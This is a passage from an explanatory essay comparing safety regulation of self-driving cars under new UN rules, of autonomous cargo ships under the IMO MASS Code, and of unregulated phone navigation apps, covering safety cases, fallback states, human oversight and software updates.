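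The required standard is the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver. This sounds stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, but nobody publishes crash rates for careful drivers. A draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard, and treats no approach as better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement by different measures. Officials were still working on the guidance after the vote, and a refined version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

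Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. One clause provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No finite number of tests could establish that, so the decision depends mainly on the safety case and the officials who judge it. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is sufficient.

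China's mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, combines a review of the safety case with confirmatory testing in a standard set of scenarios, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The tests can expose a poor car whose safety case is well written, and the review can expose a car that the manufacturer has tuned to pass known scenarios.

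Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. UN News reported that they would take effect about a month after adoption. But François Guichard, a UN official who works on the rules, expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date fits the binding regulation, since governments normally have six months to object to one.

The rules change little for Waymo's present service. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the second group is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, or to give notice that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be specific and objective, which rules out an open-ended argument. The regulation could still influence what American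 officials consider good evidence. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July. It covers cargo ships, with a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), but IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels where practicable. The code does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

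The code applies to each function that a computer or a person ashore performs in place of the ship's crew, even if sailors aboard do everything else. Ordinary automation, such as an autopilot that assists an officer, does not count. The code supplements existing safety conventions, and the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) decides where those conventions are impracticable or insufficient.

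The code is goal-based: it describes results and leaves the equipment to the designer. The goal of the navigation chapter is safe navigation. Functional requirements, such as the ability to override the navigation system, support this goal, and expected performances add detail. For example, the override should be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. The overall benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is a sensible aim but hard to measure because counts of groundings are unreliable.

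Approval has five steps: a preliminary design, its approval, testing, final approval and operation. The owner first describes what the ship will do, where, and who or what will do each task, then assesses the risks. The assessment must consider events that could affect several systems at once, such as GPS jamming. Simulation can support full-scale trials but should not replace them. A ship may start work under a provisional certificate while trials continue, within an area and period that the flag state sets.

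The code also covers failures that happen in stages. Suppose a ship loses satellite positioning in a strait but can still fix its position by radar. It is in a degraded state and may continue if the ship as a whole is within its approved limits. If the radar then fails in fog, the ship has to enter a predefined fallback state, which might mean slowing down and anchoring in a safe place. If the anchor drags, the operators follow a contingency plan, such as calling a tug. The owner has to show in advance that the fallback state is safe. There was no such assurance for the Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of a San Francisco junction to wait for an answer.

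A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from a control centre ashore. A voyage can have several masters, but only one at a time. If anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too, an important limit that IMO's announcement of the code leaves out. The master also has to approve the voyage plan and any change to it. Only one place can have control at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore must show clearly which it is. Such displays address the kind of mode confusion that sank the Manawanui.

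In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced draft of the code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring human oversight of it. The contradiction is partly verbal, because a computer can decide when to turn while a person keeps the power to stop it. The practical difficulty is more serious. Operators should always be ready to take over from an autonomous function without risk to the task, and should have "ample time" to understand the situation, but the code does not specify this time in seconds or set a maximum number of ships per operator. It does require each ship to have its own staffing document, and the flag state may have to review its approval if a centre takes on a second ship. Simulator results on people supervising three ships suggest that this review should be demanding.

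Friedman also points out that the law of the sea defines marine pollution as something humans do, so a spill caused by software might fall outside the definition. This seems unlikely to excuse anyone in practice, since people own the ship and a human master is responsible for it, but the legal question is still unsettled.

Software updates get more attention here than in most rules. An update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability requires an additional survey, and the owner must re-evaluate the description of the ship's operations after any software change. These requirements guard against the problem in the flood example. They could also delay an urgent correction, so flag states will need a quick way to survey small changes.

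Because the code is voluntary, governments can try it before a mandatory version binds them. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a committee meeting in December 2026 is to restart the working group that will plan a trial phase, and drafting of the mandatory version follows in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. It also reports that the mandatory code does not have to wait for the trial phase to finish. If it doesn't wait, it could miss evidence on staffing that the trial could supply and the voluntary code lacks.

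### What applies to a navigation app

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a phone navigation app before drivers use it. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation asked Congress for explicit power over such apps, mainly because they distract drivers, and did not get it. In 2016 NHTSA proposed voluntary guidelines for what drivers see and touch on phones and other portable devices. These could reduce deaths from distraction, but they don't cover route errors, such as directing a driver across a missing bridge.

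European rules on traffic information require road authorities to share data such as closures and weight limits in standard digital formats, and they place some duties on the services that use the data. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic, a description that fits a traffic-signal control system better than an app that advises one driver. None of these rules requires a company to test its routes before release or submit a safety case. Liability rules that may apply after a crash encourage companies to take care, but only a court can decide whether they took enough.

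One can reasonably argue that navigation apps should not need a safety case, because the driver can see the road and most wrong directions cause only a few minutes' delay. A full safety case for every road on Earth would also be impossible to write. But a company could make a much narrower claim, such as that it checks every report of a missing bridge within two days and stops routing drivers over the bridge in the meantime. Anyone with access to the company's logs could check whether this was true, and what happened to any reports that the bridge over Snow Creek had collapsed.
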